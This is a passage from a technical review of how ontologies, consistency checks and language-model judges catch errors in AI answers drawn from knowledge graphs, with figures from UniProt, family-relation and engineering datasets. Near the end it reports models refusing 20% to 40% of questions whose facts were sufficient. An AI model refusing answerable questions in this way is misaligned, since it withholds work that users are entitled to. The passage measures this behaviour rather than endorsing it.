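If 250 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the expert-written ontology would flag about 47 of them (18.9%), along with 126 of the 750 correct answers (16.8%). Its precision would be 47 ÷ 173, or 27%. The data-derived ontology would flag about 20 wrong answers and 26 correct ones, for a precision of 44%.

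If the two rates stay the same, precision changes with the model's accuracy as follows.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Expert-written ontology | Data-derived ontology |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 15.5% (as in the experiment) | 17% | 30% |
| 25% | 27% | 44% |
| 50% | 53% | 70% |

Equivalently, a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by c ÷ f. That factor is 1.1 for the expert-written ontology and 2.3 for the data-derived one. A random flag has a factor of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Orzechowski and colleagues mention that Google requires the automated analyses in its code reviews to keep false positives below 10% of flags. If 25% of answers are wrong, meeting that standard requires a factor above 27.

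The standard becomes harder to meet as models improve, because a more accurate model leaves fewer errors to find. *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) reran 11 questions from the insurance benchmark, this time with models writing queries in SQL, the language of ordinary databases. GPT-4 had answered 32.7% correctly in 2023, and two models from early 2026 each answered 64.5% correctly. Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells an alternative to having models write SQL, so the company had no incentive to overstate how well the newer models write it.

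Sonnet answered 95.6% of the generated UniProt questions correctly, but only 11.8% of 170 questions that biologists and database staff had published. Most of its answers to the published questions were wrong, so most flags were right whichever check raised them. The expert-written ontology's precision on these questions was 8.7 points above that of random flags. On similar questions about Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, it did no better than chance.

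### Artificial faults are easier to catch

Real errors were scarce, so Orzechowski and colleagues also deliberately damaged correct queries. They inserted invented names, swapped classes and properties for others of a different type, and changed the meaning, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum. This produced 9,753 faults that altered the answer. They tested for false alarms on 3,630 queries that still gave the correct answer.

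The expert-written ontology caught 60.1% of these artificial faults, over three times its rate on real errors, and the data-derived ontology caught 75.6%. Their false-alarm rates were 15.0% and 9.7%. If 25% of answers were wrong, these rates would give precisions of 57% and 72%, about twice the figures for real answers. A developer who tested a checker only on artificial faults would therefore greatly overestimate how well it works on real answers.

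The simple rule of retrying whenever a query returned nothing would have caught 79.2% of the faults, more than any single ontology did, with no false alarms. The same rule caught only 2.5% of the real errors, because nearly all the models' wrong queries returned plausible results. The models had run their queries and seen the results before answering, so they had a chance to correct the obvious failures.

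| Kind of artificial fault | Returned no rows | Expert-written | Data-derived | Model-written, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Swap for a different type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Swap of one constant for another of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Change of meaning | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The artificial faults still matter, because Orzechowski and colleagues used them to decide the claims about checks that they had registered in advance. They set their main comparisons and the smallest differences that would count before running any test question, so they could not choose favourable comparisons afterwards. With each question weighted equally, the expert-written ontology flagged correct queries at a rate 8.6 points higher than the data-derived one and 15.7 points higher than the masked model-written ones. Both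 differences exceed the registered margin of 5 points. The comparison on real answers was exploratory, so its figures are less certain, but the expert-written ontology raised the most false alarms there too.

### Why correct answers fail the check

To find the cause of the false alarms, Orzechowski and colleagues switched on the parts of the expert-written ontology one at a time.

| Active checks | Wrong real answers flagged | Correct real answers flagged |
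|---|---|---|
| Class membership | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Also domain and range axioms | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Also a requirement to declare every term | 18.9% | 16.8% |

Checking class membership alone was fairly precise but caught very few errors. Adding domain and range axioms, the basis of the 2024 check, brought in more false alarms than catches and raised the false-alarm rate more than the catch rate. Requiring the ontology to declare every class and property in the query more than doubled the catch rate but also nearly doubled the false alarms. The ontology's seven disjointness axioms made no difference.

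Two annotators then examined 32 false alarms from four public graphs, without knowing which model had written the answers. All 32 answers were correct. The annotators agreed on the cause in 28 cases, of which 17 involved a term the ontology did not declare and 11 came from a closed-world reading of a missing type.

A check can flag a correct answer because the answer needs a term the ontology doesn't declare. Rhea's ontology omits four properties that its data uses between 15,032 and 90,295 times each. The check against it flagged 23% to 63% of the correct answers from the six models that gave enough of them to measure. In a private graph of nearly a billion triples, 94.2% of the triples used names that differed from the ontology's, mostly because someone had renamed declared terms. The check flagged 56% to 73% of correct answers there. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 of the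 ontology's terms to the names in the data, the false-alarm rate rose to 70% to 85%, presumably because the renamed terms had kept many of the ontology's other rules from applying.

UniProt's ontology also conflicts with its own data. It defines the values of the property "maximum" as floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals, but all 139 values in the graph are integers. The web standard for datatypes treats the two formats as separate, so a strict datatype check would reject a correct answer that used any of these values. The ontology also limits five other properties to one value per entry, but some entries have two. Such conflicts are easy to find by validating the graph against its ontology before using either as a checker. They were not a common cause of false alarms, and accounted for none of the 28 cases on which the annotators agreed.

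### Wrong answers with the right types

The checks test whether the parts of a query fit together, so a query can pass even when it answers a different question from the one asked. Orzechowski and colleagues give the example "Who founded Dublin?" If the model instead writes a query for people born in Dublin, the subject is a person and the object is a place, as the ontology requires. The query passes and returns real people who may not have founded the city.

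The annotators also examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, and they agreed on the kind of error in 41. In 21 of these, the model had followed the wrong path through the graph, as in the Dublin example, and in 13 it had applied the wrong filter or scope. A check on structure could have detected almost none of the missed errors, even with a flawless ontology.

Swapping constants, as in the table of artificial faults, is the same kind of mistake as requesting factory station S5 instead of S4. Both stations have the same type, so an ontology provides no basis for choosing between them.

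### What happened after a flag

Each flag triggered one retry. The software told the model that its earlier answer had been set aside, named the constraint it had violated and asked for a final answer. *ErrorLLM* (2026), which studied the repair of SQL queries, breaks the effect of such retries into four quantities:

net gain = wrong answers flagged × share fixed − correct answers flagged × share corrupted

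The expert-written ontology flagged about 99 wrong answers and 480 correct ones. On retry, the models fixed 28 of the wrong answers and corrupted 5 of the correct ones, a net gain of 23 answers out of 3,383, or 0.7 percentage points. Nearly five in six retries were unnecessary, so retrying was worthwhile only because the models corrupted just 1% of the flagged correct answers. The retries also took a lot of computation, with a median of about 66,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 46 seconds each.

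When the message said only "Please re-check your answer", the models fixed about 20 wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong. The registered comparison detected no difference in accuracy between the two messages. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model a second attempt, regardless of what the ontology check found. Retrying the same number of randomly chosen answers would be a useful further test.

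Together, the expert-written and data-derived checks caught only three more wrong answers than the expert-written ontology alone, and they raised 28 more false alarms.

### A language model as the judge

A language model can judge whether a query answers the question, which a structural check cannot do. In the UniProt experiment, each model judged its own answers after reading the question, the query, the results and the answer. This self-check caught 40.3% of the wrong answers, twice as many as the expert-written ontology, with slightly fewer false alarms. It was about as precise as the data-derived ontology and caught about five times as many errors.

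The judges did far better on artificial faults than on real answers. Sonnet and Haiku each caught at least 98% of the artificial faults, including all 41 changes of meaning that they judged. The choice of judge probably explains part of the drop on real answers. A model that misinterpreted a question when writing the query may misinterpret it again when judging, and some of the models judging their own work were much weaker than Sonnet and Haiku.

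Acting on the judges' flags lowered accuracy. After reading the judge's reason, the models fixed 40 wrong answers but made 83 correct ones wrong. About 18% of the correct answers flagged by a judge became wrong, compared with 1% of those flagged by the expert-written ontology. This may be because a fluent objection to a query's meaning is more persuasive than a complaint about an undeclared property, especially when the query has returned sensible results. *ErrorLLM* likewise found that models readily follow instructions to correct an error, and that false alarms cancelled most of the gains from SQL repair.

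The judge's flags would be more useful to a human reviewer. The judge flagged about 674 answers, a fifth of the total, and these included about 211 of the 524 errors. A reviewer who picked the same number of answers at random would expect to find about 104 errors. Judging requires an extra model call for every answer, but an ontology check requires none unless it triggers a retry.

### Advantages built into the data-derived ontology

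Orzechowski and colleagues acknowledge that two features of the design favour the data-derived ontology. They built it from the same graph they checked, so it cannot flag a pattern that occurs there five times or more. They also used its record of which classes and properties occur together to generate the type swaps. Nearly all of these swaps created patterns absent from the data, which are what this ontology detects. Its advantage on these swaps came from those between distant parts of that record. For closer swaps, which are more like a mistake a model would make, the difference was 1.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

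The first feature affects both the artificial faults and the real answers, while the second affects only the artificial faults. The first also benefits the masked model-written ontologies. Claude kept 87% to 90% of the domain and range pairs in the data summary and added none of its own, so these ontologies are close to edited versions of the data-derived one.

Writing an ontology with a model costs less than a dollar, but the results vary. The third version that Claude wrote from unmasked names flagged 24.3% of correct real answers, compared with 3.2% and 6.6% for the first two. Ontologies by two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, flagged around 60% of correct queries in the artificial test. Each version therefore needs testing before use.

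Like the tests of PKG-DPO and the medical model, this test assumes the graph is correct. An expert-written rule might flag an error that is common in the data, which an ontology derived from that data cannot do, but this test would count the flag as a false alarm.

### Using the ontology before the query

An ontology can also go into the prompt to help the model write the query. In another registered result, accuracy across the seven models was 2.1 points higher with the data-derived ontology than with the expert-written one. The effect was largest for weaker models. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy rose from 15.7% with no ontology to 44.4% with the expert-written one and 52.7% with the data-derived one, while Sonnet's stayed between 95% and 96% in all three cases.

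Using the same ontology for the prompt and the check reduced the share of wrong answers caught. For the expert-written check, that share was 14.3 points lower when the prompt included the expert-written ontology than when it included the data-derived one. A model given the rules presumably breaks them less often, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes are ones the check cannot detect.

Other systems reduce errors by limiting the model's choices. *SAGA* (2026) uses domain and range information to remove incompatible properties before they reach the model. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Yi Ai, 2026) restricts the model further by having it choose from a list of approved concepts and paths, while ordinary software writes the query. If the question concerns policies sold by an agent, the software adds the condition that the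 person acted as the agent, so the model cannot omit it.

Ai's system answered 37 of 38 questions from the insurance benchmark correctly in all three attempts, compared with 21 for a model that wrote SQL directly. The comparison favors Ai's system, because it had business knowledge that the other model lacked and Ai developed it while looking at the benchmark. The model can still choose a valid path with the wrong meaning, but this design avoids the cycle of flagging and repair in which correct answers become wrong.

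### From proteins to engineering graphs

The UniProt study's closest test to an engineering setting used a graph of a company's products, prices and staff expertise, taken from the competition described in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (2026). For the six models with enough correct answers, the expert-written ontology flagged between 20.5% and 25.9% of those answers, while the other ontologies flagged almost none. When the prompt included the data-derived ontology and the expert-written one served as the check, retries lowered Qwen3.8's accuracy by 3.8 points.

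Engineering graphs can violate their own rules, as biological ones can. The European Union Agency for Railways publishes a graph of tracks and equipment, along with SHACL rules for validating it. One rule requires the maximum current a train may draw to be a single whole number of at most four digits. In *Keeping track of errors*, Chiem Dao, Atemezing and Debruyne (2026) applied the official rules to data from 44 contributors and found about 1.2 million violations. Adding the remaining graphs in the published dataset, including extra versions of the ontology, raised the count to 2.8 million, although those graphs contained only about 50,000 of the 33.6 million triples. Many of the violations may be real errors in the data. But a checker that applied these rules to a model's answers would also flag answers that reported the graph accurately, and the number of flags would depend heavily on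 which files were loaded.

Outdated versions also cause failed checks in building data. In *Evidence-Carrying Validation for Knowledge Graphs*, Fierro (2026) tested 45 building models against the current version of Brick, an ontology for building equipment, and 3.1% of the checks failed. Some failed because the models predate that version and use terms that Brick has since retired. Fierro warns against treating the figure as a measure of the models' quality.

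Fierro's validator helps with diagnosis because it records the evidence for every pass as well as every failure. In one example, a fault-detection program needs three temperature sensors on an air-handling unit, each with a stated unit of measurement. The check fails, and the record shows that all three sensors are present but one has no unit of measurement. The other two use degrees Fahrenheit, so software can propose that unit for the third. An ordinary SHACL report would not list the two sensors that passed. On the building models, recording this evidence took about twice as long as ordinary validation.

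The UniProt percentages do not apply to a check such as the 5-to-500-ampere limit for TIG welding, because the study tested types, declared terms and number formats, but not whether a number was too large. A numeric bound can raise false alarms for a different reason, such as an expert setting it too narrowly for keyhole welding.

A data-derived ontology would also be harder to build for a small engineering graph. The welding graph described earlier has fewer than three relationships per entity, so many valid combinations would occur fewer than five times, and the ontology would reject them. Lowering the threshold from five to one would accept every pattern in the graph, including any data-entry mistake. Factory records may be plentiful enough to meet the threshold, but some contain errors. If five maintenance records listed a technician in the machine field, the ontology would accept technicians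 as machines.

The empty-result rule also needs care. It would have caught the query for "BOND-1", the station that did not exist. But a search for serious defects in a factory may return nothing because there were none, and retrying would then waste time or encourage the model to find a defect somewhere else.

A team can measure its checker's false-alarm rate without running a model, by writing queries that experts know to be correct and counting how many the checker flags. A hundred varied queries would be enough to reveal a rate like UniProt's 16.8%, which should produce about 17 false alarms. If the checker flags none, its true rate for queries of that kind is probably below 3%. Measuring the catch rate takes longer because the team needs real mistakes by the model it plans to use.

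## Missing and contradictory facts in the graph

The UniProt experiment treated the graph as correct, but real graphs are missing some facts and contain false ones. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can detect either problem in the facts it selects for a language model. It uses a derivability check, which tests whether an answer follows from the selected facts, and a consistency check, which tests whether those facts conflict with one another.

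### One family, three mistakes

Suppose somebody asks how Tom is related to Sam. (The example follows one in the paper, with invented names.) The software selects two facts: Mia is Sam's sister, and Tom is Mia's father. It applies the rule that the father of a person's sibling is also that person's father, and derives that Tom is Sam's father. Three mistakes could spoil this derivation.

| Mistake | Derivability check | Consistency check | Result |
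|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that Tom is Mia's father is missing | Fails, because no answer follows | Finds no conflict | Caught |
| An extra, false fact makes Sam a parent of Mia | Passes, because Tom is still Sam's father | Finds a conflict, because Sam and Mia are siblings | Caught |
| The graph wrongly lists Tom as Mia's brother | Passes, and makes Tom Sam's brother | Finds no conflict | Missed |

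The consistency check tests a fact by comparing it with another chain of facts that joins the same two people. The sister fact implies that Sam and Mia are siblings, so Sam cannot be Mia's parent. The check shows that the facts conflict, but not which one is false. When the graph falsely lists Tom as Mia's brother, no other chain joins them, so the check has nothing to compare that fact with.

Jwa and colleagues measured how often this happens by corrupting the graph before the software selected its facts. On CLUTRR, a benchmark of generated family stories, 97.9% of the questions with a corrupted fact ended in a wrong answer that neither check flagged. On PathQuestion and WebQSP, two sets of questions about the public graph Freebase, the figures were 41.1% and 43.1%. In nearly all the other cases, the software didn't select the false fact, couldn't derive an answer from it or reached the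 right answer anyway, so the consistency check contributed almost nothing to the lower figures.

Even the family rule needs a condition, because half-sisters can have different fathers. The derived answers are over 99% accurate on CLUTRR, but its labels come from the same rules as the check, so this result shows that the answers agree with those rules, not that they are correct for real families.

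### Fewer answers, but more of them right

No rulebook exists for questions people write themselves, so the software uses similar training questions to learn which relations to follow. For "who did vladimir lenin marry?", it follows a link from Lenin to a marriage record, then one from the record to Nadezhda Krupskaya. The derivability check passes if enough of the similar questions agree on the links and the links lead to an answer. A stricter version also requires the links to lead to exactly one answer.

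Jwa and colleagues tested both versions on 500 questions from WebQSP, which come from web searches, and 1,501 from ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), which adds steps and conditions to such questions. They had devised the strict version after seeing some earlier results, so they reserved these questions for the test and set a target of 80% precision in advance.

| Version of the check | WebQSP: questions answered | Answers right | CWQ: questions answered | Answers right |
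|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer follows | 44.4% | 81.5% | 9.7% | 62.1% |
| Exactly one answer follows | 17.6% | 89.8% | 4.9% | 95.9% |

The strict version met its target on both datasets, but it left more than four-fifths of the WebQSP questions and 95% of the CWQ questions unanswered. The loss is worthwhile on CWQ, where the strict version gives up about 48 answers per 1,000 questions and only 13 of them would have been right. On WebQSP it gives up 268 per 1,000, of which about 204 would have been right. That loss is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good.

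The questions that pass are also fairly easy. On the main CWQ test, 96.4% of the derived answers that passed the strict version were right, and GPT-5, since superseded, answered 93.3% of the same questions correctly.

An answer can follow from the facts and still be wrong, because the software may have followed the wrong links or missed a condition in the question. On WebQSP, the links and conditions it chose matched the annotated ones for only 79.3% of the questions that passed. Gaps in the data also cause errors. The versions of Freebase in these tests contain no dates or numbers, so the software cannot apply a condition such as "in 2010". About 29% of the CWQ questions need a date, a number or something similar, and when such a question passed the basic check, the answer was right only 3.1% of the time. The CWQ graphs contain no correct answer to 19.3% of the test questions.

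### Most facts have nothing to contradict them

In the tests with planted contradictions, the consistency check caught at least 99.8% of them when it used CLUTRR's rules. Without rules, it can learn from the graph which relations tend to occur together. It takes random walks through the graph and counts which relation directly joins the two ends of each walk. If two people joined by a "sister" link are never parent and child, a fact that makes one the other's parent is suspicious. This learned version caught 83% to 100% of the planted contradictions, depending on their type.

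Most of the planted contradictions, however, have the second path that the check needs, because each one conflicts with a fact already selected. Ordinary facts rarely have a second path. Among the facts the software selected for WebQSP and CWQ, only 451 of the 17,881 between named entities (2.5%) had one. The check could not assess the rest, apart from a few covered by a simpler test for duplicate values.

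When a second path was available, the check flagged 27.6% of the facts that had not been confirmed as errors. Its overall false-alarm rate was only about 1% because most sets of facts contained nothing it could check. Of the 126 facts it flagged, only two had been confirmed as errors by language models that compared the facts with Wikidata, and GPT-5 later disagreed with both of those labels. Under either set of labels, the check did not separate real errors from true facts.

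The 2.5% figure is low partly because good retrieval leaves little redundancy. The software keeps only about 15 to 19 facts per question, and seven open-weight models answered WebQSP questions more accurately with these short lists than with a rival system's lists of 100 facts. Nearly all the longer lists contained at least one fact with a second path, yet the check flagged only 1.2% of them, whether or not a reversed fact had been planted. Longer lists contain more rare but true combinations, which make a false one harder to recognise. For an engineering graph, it might be better to store the same limit from two independent handbooks, so that a misprint in one conflicts with the other.

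### Conflicts that are not errors

The test for duplicate values needs no second path. If at least 99% of subjects in the graph have only one value for a relation, as with a person's place of birth, the software flags any second value. The test caught 96.4% of the second values that Jwa and colleagues planted. This check would work well for drill diameters, but many engineering quantities have several correct values.

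*Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a sensor with two modes. In low-power mode it delivers data at up to 100 Hz and draws 10 microamperes. In high-performance mode it reaches 1 kHz and draws 200 microamperes. A graph that stores these four numbers without the modes appears contradictory. Keeping only the better value of each pair would be worse, since the graph would then describe a sensor that delivers 1 kHz on 10 microamperes. Software also has to convert the units before comparing values, or it would rank 100 Hz above 1 kHz.

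The paper therefore defines completeness over both the individual claims in a datasheet and the relationships between them. A graph with all four numbers but no modes lacks the relationships that make the numbers usable. The conditional bounds recommended for welding currents address the same problem.

Revisions to a standard can conflict with earlier versions. *The Revision Is the Evidence* (2026), on audits of 5G security standards, points out that an answer can preserve the wording of a clause and still be wrong because a later version has replaced it. Its graph stores each version of a clause as a separate entity and links the versions in order of revision.

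Ordinary documents seldom have such a clear history. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a general-purpose retrieval system, records a fact's period of validity only if the text states one, and treats undated facts as always valid. To retire old facts, a developer lists pairs of relations that cannot both hold between the same two entities, such as "approved for" and "banned for". If a newer document bans a filler alloy for a job that an older one approved it for, the software marks the approval as superseded but keeps it for reference.

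This rule would not detect a changed limit. "Maximum current 500 A" and "maximum current 450 A" have different objects, so they don't join the same two entities, and both would stay in force. The software also needs the correct order of the documents, or an old manual could override the current standard.

Maintenance records contain conflicts from the start. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) reports missing codes, vague categories and maintenance types that don't match the work described in the text. Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, found similar problems in records from a rice-processing plant. Staff had labelled some bearing and belt replacements "preventive" and comparable work "corrective". One elevator had three separate work orders within a month, and nothing in the records linked them as a recurring problem.

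### How complete and accurate engineering graphs are

Measurements are scarce, and most come from small or artificial tests. One of the clearest comes from work on piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how a process plant's equipment, valves and instruments connect. Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, used Gemini 3 Pro to turn two of these drawings into graphs. The smaller, of a nitrogen plant, has 38 items and 53 connections, and the larger has 73 and 101. The researchers built the correct graphs by hand and ran each method ten times.

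| Method | Smaller drawing: items found | Connections found | Larger drawing: items found | Connections found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 86.3% | 55.6% | 78.4% | 58.9% |
| Two steps | 100% | 50.2% | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two steps, with design knowledge | 100% | 80.6% | 99.7% | 74.1% |

In the two-step method, the model first reads the equipment labels from the drawing. A separate copy of the model then infers the connections from the labels without seeing the drawing. It does much better when given a description of the process and a list of common design rules, but it is still reconstructing how such plants are usually built, so it could easily miss an unusual bypass pipe, which may be the detail a safety check needs.

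On average, the best graph of the nitrogen plant differed from the correct one in 24 places. About 10 of these were missing or wrong connections, so the other 14 or so were probably connections the model added. Errors also build up along a path. If each connection independently has an 80.6% chance of being right, a path of five is entirely right only 34% of the time. The safety rules for the mixing plant described earlier came from following such connections.

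For maintenance records, Raj wrote extraction rules and tested them on 400 work orders. The software identified the failed component correctly in 96.2% of cases and the type of failure in 88.9%. It found a root cause for only 62% of the failures, but every one it found was correct, because it reads causes only from the fields where technicians record them. These figures are optimistic, as Raj acknowledges, because the orders are synthetic and Raj wrote the software's list of abbreviations alongside the program that generated the orders. A credible test would need 50 to 100 hand-labelled orders from a real plant.

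GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model, did worse than the rules on every field. It classified real failures as planned work because they were labeled "preventive". When Raj let the model's output override the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the graph. Wrong labels in the source had led to missing facts, which are harder to notice than contradictory ones.

Building codes seem harder still. *ARCEAK* (2025), a system that turns building regulations into automatic checks, assigned the right type to 63.1% of the elements it extracted from rules and found 71.3% of those it should have. The baseline scored 4.2% and 2.0% on the same measures.

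*IndustryAssetEQA* (2026) reports a much higher figure for a graph of equipment failures. Software compared 1,004 candidate triples with ISO-style specifications and classified 96.0% of them as valid. However, support for individual relation types ranged from below 10% to about 77%, so "valid" must be a looser standard than "supported by the specification". The figure also covers only extracted triples, so a graph could lack half of all known failures and still score 100%.

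*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) measured a gap in coverage. Its graph, which described chillers and air-handling units, could answer none of a public benchmark's 88 scenarios about other equipment, such as pumps, turbines and transformers.

Routine validation would not have found this gap. The validator in *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (2026) checks whether each entity has its mandatory properties and a record of its origin, and whether all 123 relations respect their domain and range axioms. These checks can find a machine with a missing property, but they can't detect that a machine was never entered in the graph.

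### Repairing facts with an ontology

Misra and colleagues (2026), in *KGCQual*, argue that checks on finished graphs assume reliable triples, although most errors in automatically built graphs arise earlier, during extraction. Loconte, Hospedales and Cornelio (2026), in *Better Later Than Sooner*, show how an ontology can help to correct these errors. Their system first lets a language model extract triples freely and matches the types and relations to Wikidata's. It then looks for triples that violate a domain or range axiom and applies one or more of these repairs:

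- **Swap the subject and object.** "George Orwell, author, *Animal Farm*" is the wrong way round, because the subject of "author" must be a book and the object a person.
- **Replace the relation.** "*Animal Farm*, distribution format, Penguin Books" becomes "*Animal Farm*, publisher, Penguin Books".
- **Add a type.** If the graph lists *Animal Farm* only as a written work, the system can add the more specific type "book".

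The software makes simple swaps by itself. For other violations, a language model reads the source passage and chooses a repair, or none if the passage doesn't support any.

On text from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the repairs raised the share of triples that satisfied the ontology from 63.4% to 96.8% with one model and from 67.9% to 98.4% with another. The system discarded hardly any triples. But when a language model used the graphs to answer questions, its F1 scores were 1.0 to 2.2 points lower after the repairs in all four comparisons. Loconte and colleagues reasonably conclude that the repairs preserved most of the meaning.

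One likely reason is that a language model can interpret "George Orwell, author, *Animal Farm*" despite the wrong order. Database queries need the correct order, and the repairs did help with those. The number of query patterns with at least 100 matches in the graph rose from 885 to 1,142 with the first model and from 823 to 1,055 with the second.

As in the UniProt experiment, mistakes that leave the types right still pass the ontology check. "Sam is Mia's parent" and "Mia is Sam's parent" both satisfy the ontology, because Sam and Mia are both people. Adding a type can also hide a mistake. If the extraction made Penguin Books the author of *Animal Farm*, labelling Penguin Books a person would satisfy the axiom. The source passage in the prompt should make that label less likely, but the ontology would not.

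*Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text* (Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) extracts candidate triples with three prompts, then filters them by their support in the source text. A triple passes if two prompts agree on it and the names of its subject and object both appear in the text, if a quoted passage supports it, or, failing those, if the names roughly match the text. On one benchmark, filtering raised the F1 score from 0.64 to 0.69 and "ontology conformance" from 0.92 to 0.98.

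Conformance here means only that the relation's name is in the ontology, so "Albert Einstein, birthplace, Paris" would conform. The filters could also pass a triple that had lost a "not", if two prompts produced the same mistake. Like GraphEval, they test whether the text supports a triple, not whether it is true. In an example from Tiwari and colleagues, the true statement that Einstein was Swiss should fail because the source sentence doesn't mention it.

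*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) has the most useful data on what such filters remove. The last two columns of this table are calculated from its published counts and percentages.

| Filter | Triples kept | Kept triples that are correct | Wrong triples removed | Correct triples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39,964 | 94.05% | – | – |
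| Ontology stage | 28,914 | 94.29% | 31% | 27% |
| Validator | 32,436 | 98.86% | 84% | 15% |
| All three stages | 23,327 | 98.96% | 90% | 39% |

The ontology stage removed wrong triples at almost the same rate as correct ones, much like the expert-written ontology in the UniProt experiment. It may still help keep the graph's vocabulary uniform, but it did little to improve accuracy. The full set of stages removed about 130 more wrong triples than the validator alone, and about 9,000 more correct ones. A language model judged which triples were correct, and its figure for the full pipeline closely matched a check by three people, who found 625 of 631 triples correct.

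The ontology may also contain mistakes, especially if a language model wrote it. In *Pitfalls in AI-Generated Ontologies*, Lisena, Plu and colleagues examined two generated ontologies with 361 and 601 classes. In one case, "data provider" was a kind of company, but a disjointness axiom prevented anything from being both. A reasoner would find a contradiction in every correct record of a data provider. Such logical errors affected at most 0.5% of classes. Doubtful hierarchies, such as "asset protection" as a kind of wrongdoing, were more common, at 8% to 9%. Lisena and colleagues have not yet checked the flagged items by hand and caution that some may be acceptable.

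### Accept, flag or abstain

When the graph cannot decide a claim, a system can accept the claim, flag it for a person to review, or abstain by withholding it. Suppose the claim has a probability q of being wrong, acting on a wrong claim costs L, a review costs r, and going without an answer costs a. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

- Accept: q × L
- Flag: r
- Abstain: a

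Suppose a wrong machining value costs $450, as Hoang and colleagues assumed for ARKNESS, while a review costs $15 and a missing answer causes a delay worth $40. Accepting is the cheapest choice only if fewer than 3.3% of undecided claims are wrong. If no reviewer is available, accepting is cheaper than abstaining as long as fewer than 8.9% are wrong. If a mistake could injure someone, the loss from a wrong value, L, is far larger and accepting is almost never justified.

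Estimating q is the hard part. A model's overall error rate is a poor guide, because the questions a graph cannot decide tend to be harder. Jwa and colleagues used a looser rule than the strict one to decide when a derived answer should replace the language model's. Seven open-weight models reading the same selected facts got 50.5% to 66.0% of WebQSP questions right when the questions met this rule, and 16.0% to 36.6% right when they did not. A team can estimate q for its own system by having an expert check a sample of the claims marked "unknown".

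Flagging works only if reviewers have time to look at the flags. When coverage is low, most claims are undecided, and people who see warnings on nearly every sentence will soon stop reading the warnings. Abstaining avoids this but can make the system useless, as with the strict check, which had 4.9% coverage on CWQ.

Letting the language model decide when to abstain can lead to both needless refusals and answers based on incomplete facts. In the CWQ tests, the seven models could reply that the facts were insufficient. They refused in 20% to 40% of cases where the selected facts included every correct answer, and they answered in 14% to 35% of cases where a correct answer was missing. On the family stories, three of the smaller models still answered about 60% of the questions after Jwa and colleagues had deleted a necessary fact. The derivability check caught nearly all of these deletions.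 Larger models needed the check less, and the three largest usually abstained without it on the simplest family questions.

Raj's software can also ask people to fill gaps in the graph. If a machine has failed at least twice in the same way and fewer than half of those failures have a reliable recorded cause, the software asks a technician for the usual cause and a way to confirm it. The answer is stored in the graph as a proposal until somebody verifies it. Raj has not yet tested whether technicians would answer such questions.

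A language model can fill gaps faster. In the study of industrial equipment, a model added 106 failure types for the missing machines. Answers then met the benchmark's criteria in 81.8% of the 88 scenarios. The mistakes were mostly omissions. The software labelled every addition as model-generated, so a checker can separate them from the stored facts. It would have to do the same with the predicted links in Dolci and colleagues' framework.
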